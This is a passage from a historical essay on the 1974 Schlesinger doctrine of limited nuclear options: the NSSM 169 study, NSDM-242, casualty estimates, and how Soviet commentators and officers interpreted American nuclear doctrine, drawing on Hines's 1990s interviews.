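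The working group doubted that the plan would even achieve its aim. Attacks on Soviet nuclear forces offered "little confidence" of keeping damage to the United States low, because so many Soviet weapons would survive. Large-scale retaliation also no longer seemed a believable answer to anything short of a massive attack on the United States itself, now that the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind, and this left the allies doubting the American guarantee.

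The group also found that no formal presidential guidance was in force on how to use the weapons. Apart from directives for the arms talks, the only presidential directive on nuclear policy dated from June 1969 and concerned which forces to buy. Nixon had said publicly several times that he wanted a flexible range of nuclear options, "appropriate to the provocation", but nobody at the national level had taken steps to create them. The group's proposals for doing so became the basis of the doctrine James Schlesinger announced in 1974.

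## The Schlesinger doctrine, 1974: announcing limited nuclear options

American planners estimated in 1972 that an all-out war would kill 123 million Americans and 82 million Soviet citizens if both sides had readied every weapon and the Soviet Union struck first. *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, a 1977 memorandum to President Carter from his national security adviser, Brzezinski, accompanied the Pentagon history of nuclear policy that contains these figures. A president who answered a small attack with the existing war plan could expect losses on that scale. Soviet leaders could work this out too, so they had reason to doubt that he would use the plan if they destroyed a few air bases or invaded West Germany.

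Nixon received his first briefing on the plan a week after he took office. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) reports that the briefing startled him and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, partly because neither could believe in using such attacks in a crisis over Europe, the Middle East or Asia. That May, Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the airborne command post. His chief of staff wrote in his diary that the president asked many questions about "kill results" and was obviously worried by the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths".

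In February 1970 Nixon asked publicly whether a president should have only "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians". This described assured destruction as McNamara had declared it, but the actual war plan had five options and aimed mainly at military targets. Nixon's complaint was still fair in substance, because none of the five options was small.

Kissinger pressed for smaller nuclear options from 1969 on and got little. The Joint Chiefs replied that the war plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. When he visited Strategic Air Command in 1970, his hosts deliberately withheld "certain aspects" of the plan from him. Some officials also doubted that the problem was real. At a 1969 meeting, Kissinger suggested that the Soviet Union might launch a limited attack, because nobody could rationally decide to kill 180 million people. A senior CIA official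 called such an attack the "least likely contingency".

### Four classes of attack

The inter-agency group working under the study order NSSM 169 completed its report on June 8, 1973. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, chaired the group and had already led a Pentagon study of the same question. In the report, as published by the Office of the Historian, the group sorted nuclear attacks into four classes.

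| Class | What it covers | When planners would prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack options | Massive attacks on the Soviet Union and its allies, on China and its allies, or on both | In advance |
| Selected attack options | Moderate attacks on one region or one type of military target, each drawn from a major option | In advance |
| Limited nuclear options | Smaller attacks for circumstances that nobody had foreseen | In advance, during a crisis or during a war |
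| Regional nuclear options | Attacks on advancing enemy forces, using weapons already in the area | In outline beforehand, in detail shortly before use |

The existing SIOP contained the major options and a few selected options. Commanders overseas had contingency plans for small strikes, but there was no national policy on what such strikes were for.

The group's answer was "control of escalation". American forces would first hit the enemy forces immediately involved, to deny the enemy a local gain. American forces would keep the attack within a boundary that the enemy could recognize, and keep in reserve a much larger attack on things its leaders valued. They would spare the enemy's national headquarters, communications and warning sensors. Soviet leaders could then see that the attack was small, keep control of their own forces, and negotiate.

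The group conceded that the concept "may not work" unless Soviet leaders had some limit to the losses they would accept and still had the means to pause and reconsider. It also judged that control would be harder to keep if the attack was large, hit targets inside either superpower, or hit strategic nuclear forces.

The secret employment guidance that followed in April 1974 included options that met none of these conditions. The first selected attack option in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) was meant to neutralize the Soviet nuclear threat to the United States. Its suggested targets included missile sites, bomber and submarine bases, national command centers, and the sensors that Soviet leaders would need to launch their missiles in time. Unless the president withheld attacks on the command centers and sensors, the option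 would have deprived Soviet leaders of information about the attack, even though the theory depended on their restraint.

Several officials doubted the theory itself. General John Meyer, who commanded Strategic Air Command, said in April 1973 that the Soviets were unlikely to see any attack "exceeding a few missiles" as limited, particularly in a crisis. At a White House meeting on August 9, Kissinger predicted that Soviet leaders would be looking for excuses not to escalate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, answered that they might escalate through misunderstanding. That December, planners at the State Department, which Kissinger now also headed, warned him that the new thinking could weaken deterrence and make officials overconfident. According to Burr, Kissinger wrote on their paper, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

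The group also proposed a new aim for an all-out war, if control failed. The United States would destroy what the enemy needed to recover as a great power: its political leadership, the industry most important to recovery, and the armed forces that could keep order at home or seize resources abroad. The group thought this would threaten the three main power blocs in the Soviet system: the party leadership, the technocrats and the military. To close the declaratory-employment gap, it wanted officials to declare this threat publicly in place of the vaguer one against population and industry, so that "the deterrent threat and the targeting would coincide".

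Some members of the group suspected that the new aim would make little difference to civilians, because Soviet factories, ministries and barracks stood where people lived. Analysts confirmed this when they compared the first war plan written under the new guidance with its predecessor and found that expected Soviet deaths fell by only about 2 percent. The April guidance stated that the United States did not intend to target civilians "per se", but added that substantial damage to homes and population might follow anyway.

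### Planning the public message

The group worked on what to say as well as what to target. It gave four reasons for disclosing part of the new policy. The United States had promised to consult NATO on nuclear strategy, the public wanted to know what Nixon meant by flexible options, and Congress needed a rationale for weapons budgets. Finally, the group wanted foreign leaders with nuclear weapons to consider how to control escalation "rather than making automatic, preplanned responses".

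For this last reason, the public statement was a working part of the war plan. A Soviet commander who had never heard of limited strikes would probably take the first warhead for the start of a general attack, but one who had read about them for years might at least wait to see whether more warheads followed. NSDM-242, the presidential directive that adopted the policy, called for limits on violence that could be "clearly and credibly communicated to the enemy" (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022).

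The group then considered each audience separately.

- **Congress and the public** would ask about cost and a renewed arms race. People who believed in assured destruction alone would object loudly, though that doctrine also had critics who would welcome the change.
- **Allies** would gain a more believable American guarantee. But they might also conclude from the regional options that the United States meant to fight a nuclear war in Europe while keeping its own long-range missiles out of it. Britain and France might hear an insult to their small forces.
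- **Adversaries** might take the stress on restraint as weakness and become bolder. They might instead see a more practical policy than massive retaliation and treat American commitments with more respect.

The group also acknowledged that Soviet leaders might have assumed all along that the United States had such a policy. In that case announcing it would have little effect, since by Bayes' rule a message that confirms a confident belief barely changes it.

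The group recommended calling the change "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" for all these audiences. Officials would disclose it in stages, avoid dramatic statements, brief key members of Congress frankly, and stress that the policy was more humane than assured destruction. They would use budget requests to show that the policy did not need more money.

In private, the same group called control of escalation "a major departure from current US employment policy", and talking points written for Kissinger in 1972 had described the earlier Pentagon version as a "radical departure", according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*. Neither description was dishonest, since the weapons and the largest attacks would stay much the same while the idea of bargaining during a nuclear war was new to the plan. But the advice undercut one of the reasons for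 speaking publicly. Allies and senators would be calmest if the policy sounded familiar, but Soviet leaders would rethink their automatic responses only if they noticed a change.

### The announcement comes before the order

The staged release did not happen. On about January 7, 1974, Kissinger sent Nixon the draft directive with a covering memorandum. Kissinger wrote in *Nuclear Policy* that departments would treat the guidance as "an evolution and refinement" of existing policy, and that it "would not be made public". Three days later Schlesinger told reporters about the guidance.

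| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 8, 1973 | The NSSM 169 group estimates that turning new guidance into war plans will take 24 months |
| January 10, 1974 | Schlesinger describes the change in remarks to the press |
| January 17, 1974 | Nixon signs NSDM-242 |
| March 4, 1974 | Schlesinger makes the full public case in his posture statement |
| April 3, 1974 | Schlesinger issues the secret employment guidance |
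| January 1, 1976 | SIOP-5, the first war plan written under that guidance, takes effect |

Burr describes the January 10 remarks as informal. Schlesinger and Kissinger were rivals, and Schlesinger put his own emphasis on counterforce. The press soon spoke of the "Schlesinger Doctrine", which probably annoyed Kissinger, who had been asking for limited options for five years.

The directive Nixon signed a week later instructed the State Department to recommend how far the United States should explain its nuclear policy to other countries. It also ordered an intelligence assessment of how Moscow and Beijing would react. The CIA delivered that assessment on August 1, almost seven months after the press conference.

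Schlesinger may have begun even earlier. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* dates his disclosure of the retargeting to the previous summer, and the NSSM 169 group had mentioned "limited disclosures already made" by June 1973. Either way, the public statement came before the president's decision and long before any change in the SIOP. In 1962, by contrast, planners had new guidance well before McNamara spoke at Ann Arbor.

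The 24-month estimate proved almost exact. At the August 1973 meeting, a general on the Joint Staff had also said the work might take two years, partly because planners did not know which targets to strike to do the most damage. Kissinger told the Joint Chiefs to start as though Nixon had already signed, but SIOP-5 still did not take effect until nine days short of two years after the January remarks.

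Until then the president had the old war plan, the overseas contingency plans, and whatever the staff could improvise. His defense secretary had meanwhile told Congress that destroying Soviet cities in response to a limited attack would be "utter folly". For nearly two years, the United States was publicly discrediting its threat to destroy Soviet cities while it was preparing the limited options. The practical risk was probably modest, because Soviet leaders must already have doubted that a president would sacrifice American cities over a few bases, and they could not see how little of the new plan existed.

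### Schlesinger's stated purpose

In extracts from the posture statement published as *Strategic Forces* (Schlesinger, 1974), Schlesinger conceded that assured destruction had "a certain terrifying elegance" as a way to calculate how many weapons to buy. But he objected that Americans themselves found it hard to believe they would carry out the threat after an attack that killed few civilians, so they could not be certain that an opponent would believe it. He argued that the country needed "measured responses to aggression which bear some relation to the provocation".

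Schlesinger argued that in peacetime, a visible ability to respond selectively would remove an adversary's temptation "to consider any kind of nuclear attack". For this to work, he wrote, "a venturesome opponent must know that we have all of these capabilities." If war came anyway, the United States would hold in reserve the weapons that could destroy enemy cities and try to persuade the enemy to spare American cities in return.

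The doctrine's wartime purpose revived McNamara's 1962 offer under better conditions. By 1974 the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, rather than the few exposed ones it had once depended on. Schlesinger also noted that Soviet missiles could now selectively attack targets other than cities. Both governments were now able to hold weapons back, although neither could be sure that the other would.

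Schlesinger was also unusually open about the gap between doctrine and plans. He wrote that American war plans had "always included military targets" and that the United States had held large options other than attacking cities for many years, "despite the rhetoric of assured destruction". A Soviet analyst could have learned more about the existing SIOP from these remarks than from most of McNamara's speeches. This candor was probably more persuasive than praise of the new doctrine, since a secretary of defense gains little by admitting that his predecessors' statements misled people.

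The rest of the document complicated the message. Schlesinger reported that the Soviet Union had tested four new intercontinental missiles in a year, and that its missile force could eventually carry about 7,000 warheads of one to two megatons each. He asked for research on more accurate American warheads, partly to threaten Soviet silos more efficiently. He insisted that targeting doctrine was "quite separable" from the size of the force, and that neither side could hope to disarm the other. The Soviet Union was allowed 950 missile launchers on submarines, which an attacker could not find and destroy all at once.

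Soviet leaders could check the facts behind that last argument, so they had some reason to accept it. But a reader who found limited options and better silo-killing warheads in the same document could easily suppose that the first was an excuse for the second. The NSSM 169 group had warned that if officials did not say precisely what they meant to buy, their statements might imply purchases they did not intend, and the Soviets might respond with purchases of their own.

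When Schlesinger spoke, the administration had no policy on which forces to buy. Nixon ordered a study of that question in the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 191* (1974), on the same day that he signed NSDM-242. In its 1977 history, the Pentagon complained that observers had widely mistaken the announcement for a shift to a "silo-busting" strategy, although the changes had not required any new weapons by then. Schlesinger had wanted better silo-killing warheads for a different reason, to keep anyone from thinking that the Soviet Union had a great edge, but he was still partly responsible for the confusion.

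Congress argued about the doctrine for years. In *Counterforce Strategy*, a Senate speech on June 26, 1974, Muskie credited Schlesinger with a leading role in starting a national debate. A joint congressional committee later described a two-year move from "mutual assured destruction" to "limited nuclear war". Some eminent strategists feared that this would lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons, while others whom the committee considered equally qualified disagreed.

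### How many people would a limited attack kill?

The doctrine depended on the claim that a nuclear attack on military targets could leave most civilians alive. Schlesinger defended the claim on September 11, 1974, in closed testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He estimated that a Soviet attack on all American missile silos would kill about 800,000 people. The estimate assumed a single one-megaton warhead per silo, exploded in the air to limit fallout.

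The senators asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, to review the estimate. Its panel objected that the assumptions were too favorable. An attacker intent on destroying the silos would aim more than one warhead at each and explode some of them at ground level. The death toll also depended on the wind and on how many people found good shelter. The Pentagon recalculated in 1975 with heavier attacks and less favorable conditions, and its new estimates ranged from several million deaths to about 20 million.

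The width of the range matters as much as its upper end. A president who had lost 800,000 people might conceivably answer with a small strike and an offer to talk. After 20 million deaths, few people would have regarded the attack as limited, whatever its planners had intended. The attacker could not control the weather, so he could not be sure which outcome his strike would produce. American attacks on Soviet silos, such as the first selected option in the April guidance, had the same problem.

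Planners could keep deaths lower by choosing other targets. Schlesinger pointed out in the posture statement that airfields and many other military installations were "soft", meaning an attacker could destroy them without pinpoint accuracy. He recommended accurate, low-yield weapons exploding in the air. Such an attack could be small, but it might then not frighten the enemy.

Kissinger ran into this difficulty when he asked the Joint Chiefs for a limited option to meet a Soviet invasion of Iran. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes that the Chiefs first proposed using nearly 200 nuclear weapons against targets in the southern Soviet Union, and Kissinger was appalled that anyone could call this limited. They then proposed a nuclear mine and two other weapons to block the roads into Iran. Kissinger thought this attack was so small that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, would think the president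 was a coward.

Neither reaction was unreasonable. A limited strike had to be large enough to change Soviet leaders' estimate of what they might lose, but small enough that they would recognize it as limited. Nobody knew whether any attack could meet both conditions, and the answer would have depended on the leaders and the crisis.

### A doctrine with part of its capability

On December 2, 1974, eleven months after the press remarks, Schlesinger and the heads of the armed services met to hear Strategic Air Command's plan for a limited strike on Soviet fuel supplies. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Limited Nuclear Option (LNO) Discussion* (1974) is a partly declassified set of notes from the meeting. The briefers had designed the strike to minimize casualties away from the targets, and thought that smaller warheads could reduce them further. When someone suggested attacking what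 was apparently a radio link to Soviet submarines, the chief of naval operations said this would defeat the purpose of a limited attack. Strategic Air Command's commander would say only that the strategy's merits depended on the situation, but that it was better than many existing options.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked how the Soviets would react. Schlesinger answered that the current Soviet leaders were very conservative and would probably back down, "as always before", though the next generation might be tougher. He saw no need to rush, because he thought the United States would need limited and regional options by about 1979. In March he had told Congress that an opponent must know the United States had these capabilities.

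The meeting ended with a list of remaining tasks, including writing political guidance for limited options, testing them in war games, and studying how the Soviets saw them. It is surprising that this last task was still to be done, since the options were supposed to work by influencing Soviet leaders.

In 1977 Brzezinski told Carter that the United States had "a doctrine but with only part of the capability to implement it". By then American forces could carry out a list of approved limited options, and an order for full retaliation would very likely get through. But nobody had ensured that the president and his advisers could survive and direct a war lasting days or weeks. Soviet doctrine favored attacking command centers at the start, so the American procedures for a limited war looked unrealistic. The exercises that NSDM-242 had called for to practice these decisions "never took place".

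Officials knew before the announcement that American command centers were the weakest part of the doctrine. According to an official history quoted by Burr, a Pentagon study ordered in 1969 had concluded that the centers lacked the "combination of survivability and capability" that a limited strategic war required.

According to the Pentagon's 1977 history, planners chose limited options for their military usefulness because they knew how to calculate whether an attack would destroy a bridge or an air base. They had no comparable way to judge whether it would persuade a Soviet leader to stop. The history called the question of how much such options could influence Soviet behavior "perhaps unanswerable", but argued that the stakes justified trying.

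The doctrine lasted nonetheless. The Carter administration extended it in Presidential Directive 59, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argues that NSSM 169 and NSDM-242 set the direction of nuclear policy for every later administration. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006) reports a consensus that Schlesinger strengthened deterrence by making retaliation more believable. That may be true, but the doctrine's survival, though evidence that American officials found it useful, is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed.

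### The Soviet press responds

Kissinger had told Nixon that the policy was unlikely to harm improving relations with the Soviet Union, though the Soviets could not be expected to welcome it. *Research and Analytical Evaluation of the Soviet Union and Modernization* (Rothenberg, 1982), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, found a "torrent" of public comment in Eastern Europe before anything appeared in the Soviet Union. The first Soviet article to discuss Schlesinger's proposals specifically came out in April 1974, and another in May dealt with them mainly in footnotes. The Soviet press published its first comprehensive response only in November, ten months after the January remarks.

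Soviet specialists had followed the doctrine of flexible response throughout the 1960s, and had written about American thinking similar to Schlesinger's in articles that went to press in October and November 1973. Surprise at the idea itself therefore cannot explain the delay, and the NSSM 169 group was partly right that the policy would sound familiar in Moscow. Rothenberg thinks the formal announcement nevertheless took Soviet officials aback, and notes that they often let East European writers test a position before settling on their own. Soviet officials also had détente to protect. No senior Soviet leader attacked the doctrine directly, and most commentary came from researchers at institutes in Moscow.

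These commentators said any nuclear war would inevitably become total, whether Americans called it massive retaliation or selective strikes. They accused the United States of lowering the threshold for nuclear war, seeking a first-strike force, and trying to escape the limits that Soviet strength had placed on it. They often confused the first use of a nuclear weapon, such as against tanks in Germany, with a disarming first strike on the Soviet Union, and Rothenberg could not tell whether they did so deliberately. They also blamed Schlesinger and the Pentagon while treating Kissinger and the White House as opponents of the policy, although Kissinger had sought limited options since 1969 and Nixon had signed the order.

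Soviet officials apparently also raised the matter in private. *Cable to Scowcroft/Kissinger from Bud McFarlane* quotes a message whose writer asked how to understand Schlesinger's statement to Congress about possible nuclear use against the Soviet Union and its allies. The writer recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war in 1973.

Soviet leaders' public claim that no nuclear war could stay limited is weak evidence of what they would have done. They had good reason to make it even if they did not believe it, because limited options would not work as a threat if everyone expected their first use to end in the destruction of both countries. Soviet officers also rejected limited nuclear war, though that is separate evidence. In an August 1974 assessment that Burr summarizes, the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would improve its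 ability to fight a limited nuclear war in Europe or against China, whatever it thought of the idea. The agency considered Soviet leaders less likely to adopt limited strikes between the superpowers' homelands.

Rothenberg found the Soviet concern "genuine and intense", above all about strikes on Soviet territory. Moscow thought its new strength had left the United States unable to use nuclear weapons in a local war without risking suicide. If a president could order a small strike, Soviet leaders would instead have to choose between retreating and risking a general war, which is close to what Schlesinger hoped they would conclude.

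Soviet concern seems to have depended on what Washington did next. Comment rose after Pentagon budgets, congressional testimony and NATO meetings. According to Rothenberg, it almost disappeared after some months, once Moscow saw that Washington was doing little to put the options into effect. It grew again in 1975 and 1976, when Soviet writers began to worry that new American weapons might upset the military balance.

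## How Soviet readers interpreted American doctrine

The people in Moscow who published opinions on American nuclear doctrine were generally not the ones who planned for war. Researchers at the Institute of the USA and Canada, a civilian institute under Georgii Arbatov, followed American debates and commented on them in print. The General Staff, the central planning body of the Soviet armed forces, decided how the country would use its nuclear weapons and told outsiders very little. Its officers could read about American ideas in *Military Thought*, a restricted journal that ran articles in 1965 and 1966 on escalation theory and the point at which NATO would turn to nuclear weapons.

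The Soviet politicians whom American officials most wanted to influence took little part in interpreting American doctrine. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) describes a 1972 exercise at which Brezhnev, Prime Minister Kosygin and Defense Minister Andrei Grechko heard the results of a simulated American first strike, which killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. Brezhnev then had to press a button to order the retaliation. General Andriian Danilevich, who attended, recalled that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand trembled, and that he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders did not join another nuclear exercise through 1990 or ask seriously about nuclear strategy again. They had therefore already stopped rehearsing nuclear decisions when Schlesinger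 tried to influence those decisions in 1974.

### Two words for deterrence

Soviet translators had two words for the English "deterrence": *ustrashenie*, which means frightening someone and suggests coercion, and *sderzhivanie*, which means restraint, in the sense of holding an attacker back. Hines reports that political translators always used *ustrashenie* for American policy and *sderzhivanie* for Soviet policy. An American official who said that his country relied on deterrence probably meant to reassure, but Soviet readers read that the United States relied on intimidation.

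Hines's interviews show a less clear division. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed the research institute of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service in charge of land-based missiles, said that military experts called the American policy *sderzhivanie putem ustrasheniia*, "deterrence through terror". They described their own policy, without using either "deterrence" or "terror", as "not allowing" the United States to believe it could attack without suffering a devastating reply, or to feel secure enough to impose its will in Europe. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, applied "deterrence through terror" to both countries. The choice of words probably reflected Soviet suspicion more than it caused it, since a translator who already believed the Americans were threatening his country would naturally pick the more threatening word.

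Some American translators had a similar habit of rendering *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting". This made Soviet generals writing about their profession appear to have a special doctrine of fighting nuclear wars instead of preventing them.

### Interviews with Soviet officers, 1990–1994

John Hines had commanded a U.S. Army company in Germany and analyzed Soviet forces for the American government in the 1980s. Between January 1990 and December 1994 he interviewed former Soviet officials, mostly in Moscow and in Russian. The printed records cover 22 Soviet officers, party officials, weapons managers and analysts, as well as seven Americans, including Schlesinger, Brzezinski and Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense.

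*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a two-volume study for the Pentagon, reports that many Soviet interviewees were uncomfortable with tape recorders, especially early on. Some of the records are therefore notes, or summaries the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterward. The researchers used a standard list of questions, tried to see each person away from his colleagues, and went back to the best informed several times. Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, gave seven interviews. He had directed the writing of a top-secret, three-volume directive on how the Soviet Union would fight a major war.

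Some important witnesses are missing from the interviews. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who ran the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, agreed to an interview but died before it took place. The printed records include no career diplomat and nobody from the Institute of the USA and Canada, so they are better evidence of what soldiers and missile builders thought than of what the specialists who read American speeches told the party leadership.

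### Why they expected a first strike

Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had seen the United States as preparing for a first strike, although American officials had repeatedly said that their strategy was deterrence. The interviewees based this view mainly on American weapons and deployments, which Jervis would call indices, and gave much less weight to speeches.

| What the interviewees cited | What they inferred | Another possible reason for it |
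|---|---|---|
| Accurate missiles, many with several warheads | The Americans meant to destroy Soviet missiles and command posts | Accuracy also permitted smaller warheads and more limited attacks |
| Poorly protected missile silos | The missiles were to be fired before an attack could reach them | American planners judged the danger to silos differently |
| Refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first | The Americans were willing to start a nuclear war | NATO expected to be losing a conventional one |
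| Nuclear weapons and bases near Soviet borders | An attack would come with little warning | The United States had promised to defend its allies there |

The argument about silos shows how a careful observer could go wrong. From 1964 to 1966 the General Staff ran yearly tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, to find out what a nuclear explosion at ground level would do to a missile silo. Engineers put real missiles in silos and set off buried conventional charges between 20 meters and more than a kilometer away. Silo doors often jammed, and in some kinds of ground a shock from a kilometer away could push the silo three meters upward. Vitalii Tsygichko, an analyst who worked on the tests, calculated that an explosion in the air would be only 15 to 25 percent as effective.

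Soviet officers assumed that American scientists had made the same discovery. Soviet satellites then photographed American silos that had relatively little cover and stood close to one another and to their launch control centers. The officers concluded from this design that the Americans did not expect the missiles to survive an attack and so must have intended to fire first. The missiles appeared in Soviet documents as "first-strike weapons" for the next two decades.

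Hines suggests that the Americans used a different test, counting a Soviet missile as destroyed only if satellites could see permanent damage to its silo. This led them to favor air bursts, and they apparently expected Soviet planners to do the same. Schlesinger's 1974 casualty estimate also assumed air bursts over the silos. If American planners had not worried much about ground bursts, they would have had less reason to spread the silos out.

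The Soviets also applied their reasoning inconsistently. According to figures from two interviewees, American silos in the late 1960s could withstand ten times as much pressure as Soviet ones, so the same reasoning would have made the Soviet missiles first-strike weapons too. That would have been partly true, because Soviet commanders in the 1960s doubted that their missiles could survive an attack and planned to launch them as soon as they believed an American one was coming. They seem to have assumed that the Americans had drawn the same conclusion from the same problem.

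Memories of Germany's surprise attack in June 1941 made it attractive to plan on launching Soviet missiles before an American strike landed. Grechko said that relying on retaliation would mean waiting to be struck on the head again. Officers with this experience judged an American declaration by how many Soviet missiles would be left if it proved false.

The Soviet interviewees were right about some of the danger. NATO intended to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war in Europe, and the SIOP contained pre-emptive options. But neither fact meant that Washington was planning a surprise attack in peacetime, and the interviewees did not always distinguish between these possibilities.

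### Deterrence without accepted vulnerability

The same interviews contain testimony that the Soviet Union had accepted nuclear deterrence by the late 1960s. Akhromeev said that the country could not answer an American attack until then, and that gaining this ability made relations more stable. Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the missile industry's main research institute, said that by then the country had so many intercontinental missiles that it did not expect an American attack. This is hard to reconcile with the near-unanimous fear of a first strike, unless that fear was mainly about what the Americans would do in a serious crisis.

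Mozzhorin thought the principle became doctrine at a meeting of the Defense Council, the top body for military policy, near Yalta in July 1969. The council had to choose between two new missiles. One carried six warheads but was poorly protected, while the other carried four and was more likely to survive an attack. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the choice was really about doctrine, and that a force able to retaliate would deter the Americans. Brezhnev avoided offending either side by building both missiles, but the council adopted Keldysh's principle. Grechko signed the decision, then delayed stronger silos and mobile missiles for years.

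Raymond Garthoff, a Brookings scholar who had taken part in the arms talks with Moscow, thought Soviet acceptance went further. He believed Soviet political and military leaders considered a balance of mutual deterrence basically stable and the best way to avoid nuclear war. Hines agrees with Garthoff about much of Soviet strategy but not about this. The Soviet interviewees described the nuclear balance as unstable, because a technical advance could upset it, and several said their government had been trying to get ahead. Danilevich said the Soviet Union never regarded its own vulnerability as desirable.

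The disagreement may come partly from their sources. On this point Garthoff relied mainly on published writings and conversations with Soviet diplomats during the negotiations, while Hines relied on officers and weapons managers. Dobrynin had described a government divided along roughly those lines in 1967, so each man may have reported accurately what his contacts believed.

Danilevich also gave a practical reason for rejecting mutual assured destruction. He called it a "theoretical conclusion" because nobody could guarantee that a retaliatory strike would be launched. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired the Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union would manage to launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale American attack. The missile industry's institute put the figure at 6 percent, and the Rocket Forces' institute at 10 percent. Kalashnikov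 mainly blamed poor communications, noting that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Soviet experts who believed any of these estimates could not be sure of destroying the United States after an American first strike, so they had a reason to keep building even if they accepted McNamara's logic.

Soviet planners also learned McNamara's numbers inaccurately, if at all. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, said that Soviet planners regarded the loss of 40 to 45 percent of American GDP as unacceptable damage. He believed the American figure for the Soviet Union was 30 to 40 percent. McNamara's public standard was higher, at half of Soviet industry. Korobushin may have misremembered, but he did not seem to have learned the standard from the speeches that announced it.

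American writing did reach Soviet planners on some other points. Danilevich praised McNamara's analytical ideas as "concrete" and gave the impression that Soviet strategists had borrowed from them in the 1960s. The strategists could use McNamara's methods for deciding what to build without accepting his claim that both countries should remain vulnerable to nuclear attack.

### How far to trust the testimony

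The interviewees misdated some of the evidence they gave for fearing a first strike. Among the evidence they cited most often was the MX, a highly accurate missile with ten warheads, which they placed in the mid-1960s. The United States did not begin the MX program until the 1970s. When Hines pointed this out, Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Communist Party's defense-industry department, insisted that Soviet intelligence had noticed the name in American research circles possibly as early as 1963. He associated it with a decision to invest in accuracy. Kataev may have been right that greater accuracy worried his colleagues in the 1960s, but placing the most threatening missile of the 1980s in that decade makes American intentions look more constant than they were.

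American recollections contained similar errors. Brzezinski listed the Strategic Defense Initiative among the programs that showed what the Carter administration's nuclear policy meant, but Reagan announced that program in 1983, two years after Brzezinski left office.

The interviewees also had an interest in the answer, since men who had helped build an enormous arsenal would prefer to remember it as a response to an enemy preparing to attack. Akhromeev said that the Soviet Union never intended to use nuclear weapons first. Yet Igor Illarionov, an aide to Grechko's successor, thought that Grechko had favored a first strike even though it violated official policy. Danilevich said that doctrine called for strategic pre-emption throughout the 1960s. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya 2009) concludes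 that pre-emption was never official doctrine, and quotes testimony from a 1994 conference that Prime Minister Kosygin "very categorically" forbade officials even to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if officers had plans for pre-emption that Kosygin refused to hear about.

Soviet officials later disagreed about how much alarm there had been in Moscow in the early 1980s, when Soviet intelligence watched for signs of an American attack under the acronym RIaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Akhromeev dismissed a defector's account of the alarm as self-serving and said nobody had considered war imminent. General Gelii Batenin, who had been on Akhromeev's staff, could not recall a tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis. Kataev remembered that his department had organized night shifts because it regarded those years as a prewar period.

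The questioning also had problems. A Moscow institute carried out some of the 1993 interviews, and its president, Viktor Surikov, was one of the interviewees. Hines had argued inside the American government in the 1980s that his colleagues exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness, and the interviews largely supported him. Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office paid for the study, was not persuaded by its claim that the arms industry, rather than the military, determined how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

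The most believable parts of the testimony are those that embarrass the speakers, such as Brezhnev's trembling hand, the failing communications and the admission that Moscow sought superiority. Documents from the time also support some of it. Lectures that an Afghan colonel copied at the General Staff's academy between 1973 and 1975 taught that the Soviet Union should answer an American attack by launching before the missiles landed, and they did not allow for strategic pre-emption. The claim that Soviet officers feared an American first strike is probably sound, because so many of them made it and the fear fits the forces they built. Their accounts of when the fear began and how strong it was are less reliable.

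### Limited options, studied in secret

Schlesinger's openness did influence the General Staff. According to Hines, its planners began studying limited nuclear strikes in the early 1970s, apparently against their own instincts, because the Americans kept discussing them in public. In 1976 they began dividing a future war into phases, including one of limited nuclear strikes. From 1978 they debated whether to answer such a strike with an equal one or a larger one. If the Americans used 20 weapons, the reply might be 15 or 30. Danilevich described one package of six missiles for targets in Europe and two for the continental United States, so that Americans at home would not escape. The planners did not know whether any of this would work.

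Public discussion had therefore led a small group of Soviet officers to think about escalation as American officials had hoped. But the Americans could not see this, because Moscow continued to threaten a massive response to the use of even one nuclear weapon. Ogarkov feared that NATO would be more likely to start a limited nuclear war if it thought the Soviet Union might fight one. As Soviet planners came to understand Schlesinger's idea better, they had more reason to hide that they were considering it.

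Other witnesses denied that the idea had got so far. Korobushin said that the Rocket Forces never planned or practiced selective strikes, and Kataev said that the party leadership rejected them whenever they came up. General Iurii Kirshin, who had worked on strategy at the General Staff, suggested that the accounts conflicted because a small group in the Main Operations Directorate handled such questions and the Rocket Forces did not see its most sensitive work. East German records show that some Warsaw Pact exercises included selective nuclear strikes.

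None of this shows what the Politburo would have done. Hines asked Kataev, who had worked closely with Brezhnev's inner circle for years, how these men would have responded to three American missiles on remote military targets in Siberia. Kataev had just repeated the official line that a single warhead would bring a full response, but after thinking for some time he said, "I just don't know."

### Presidential Directive 59

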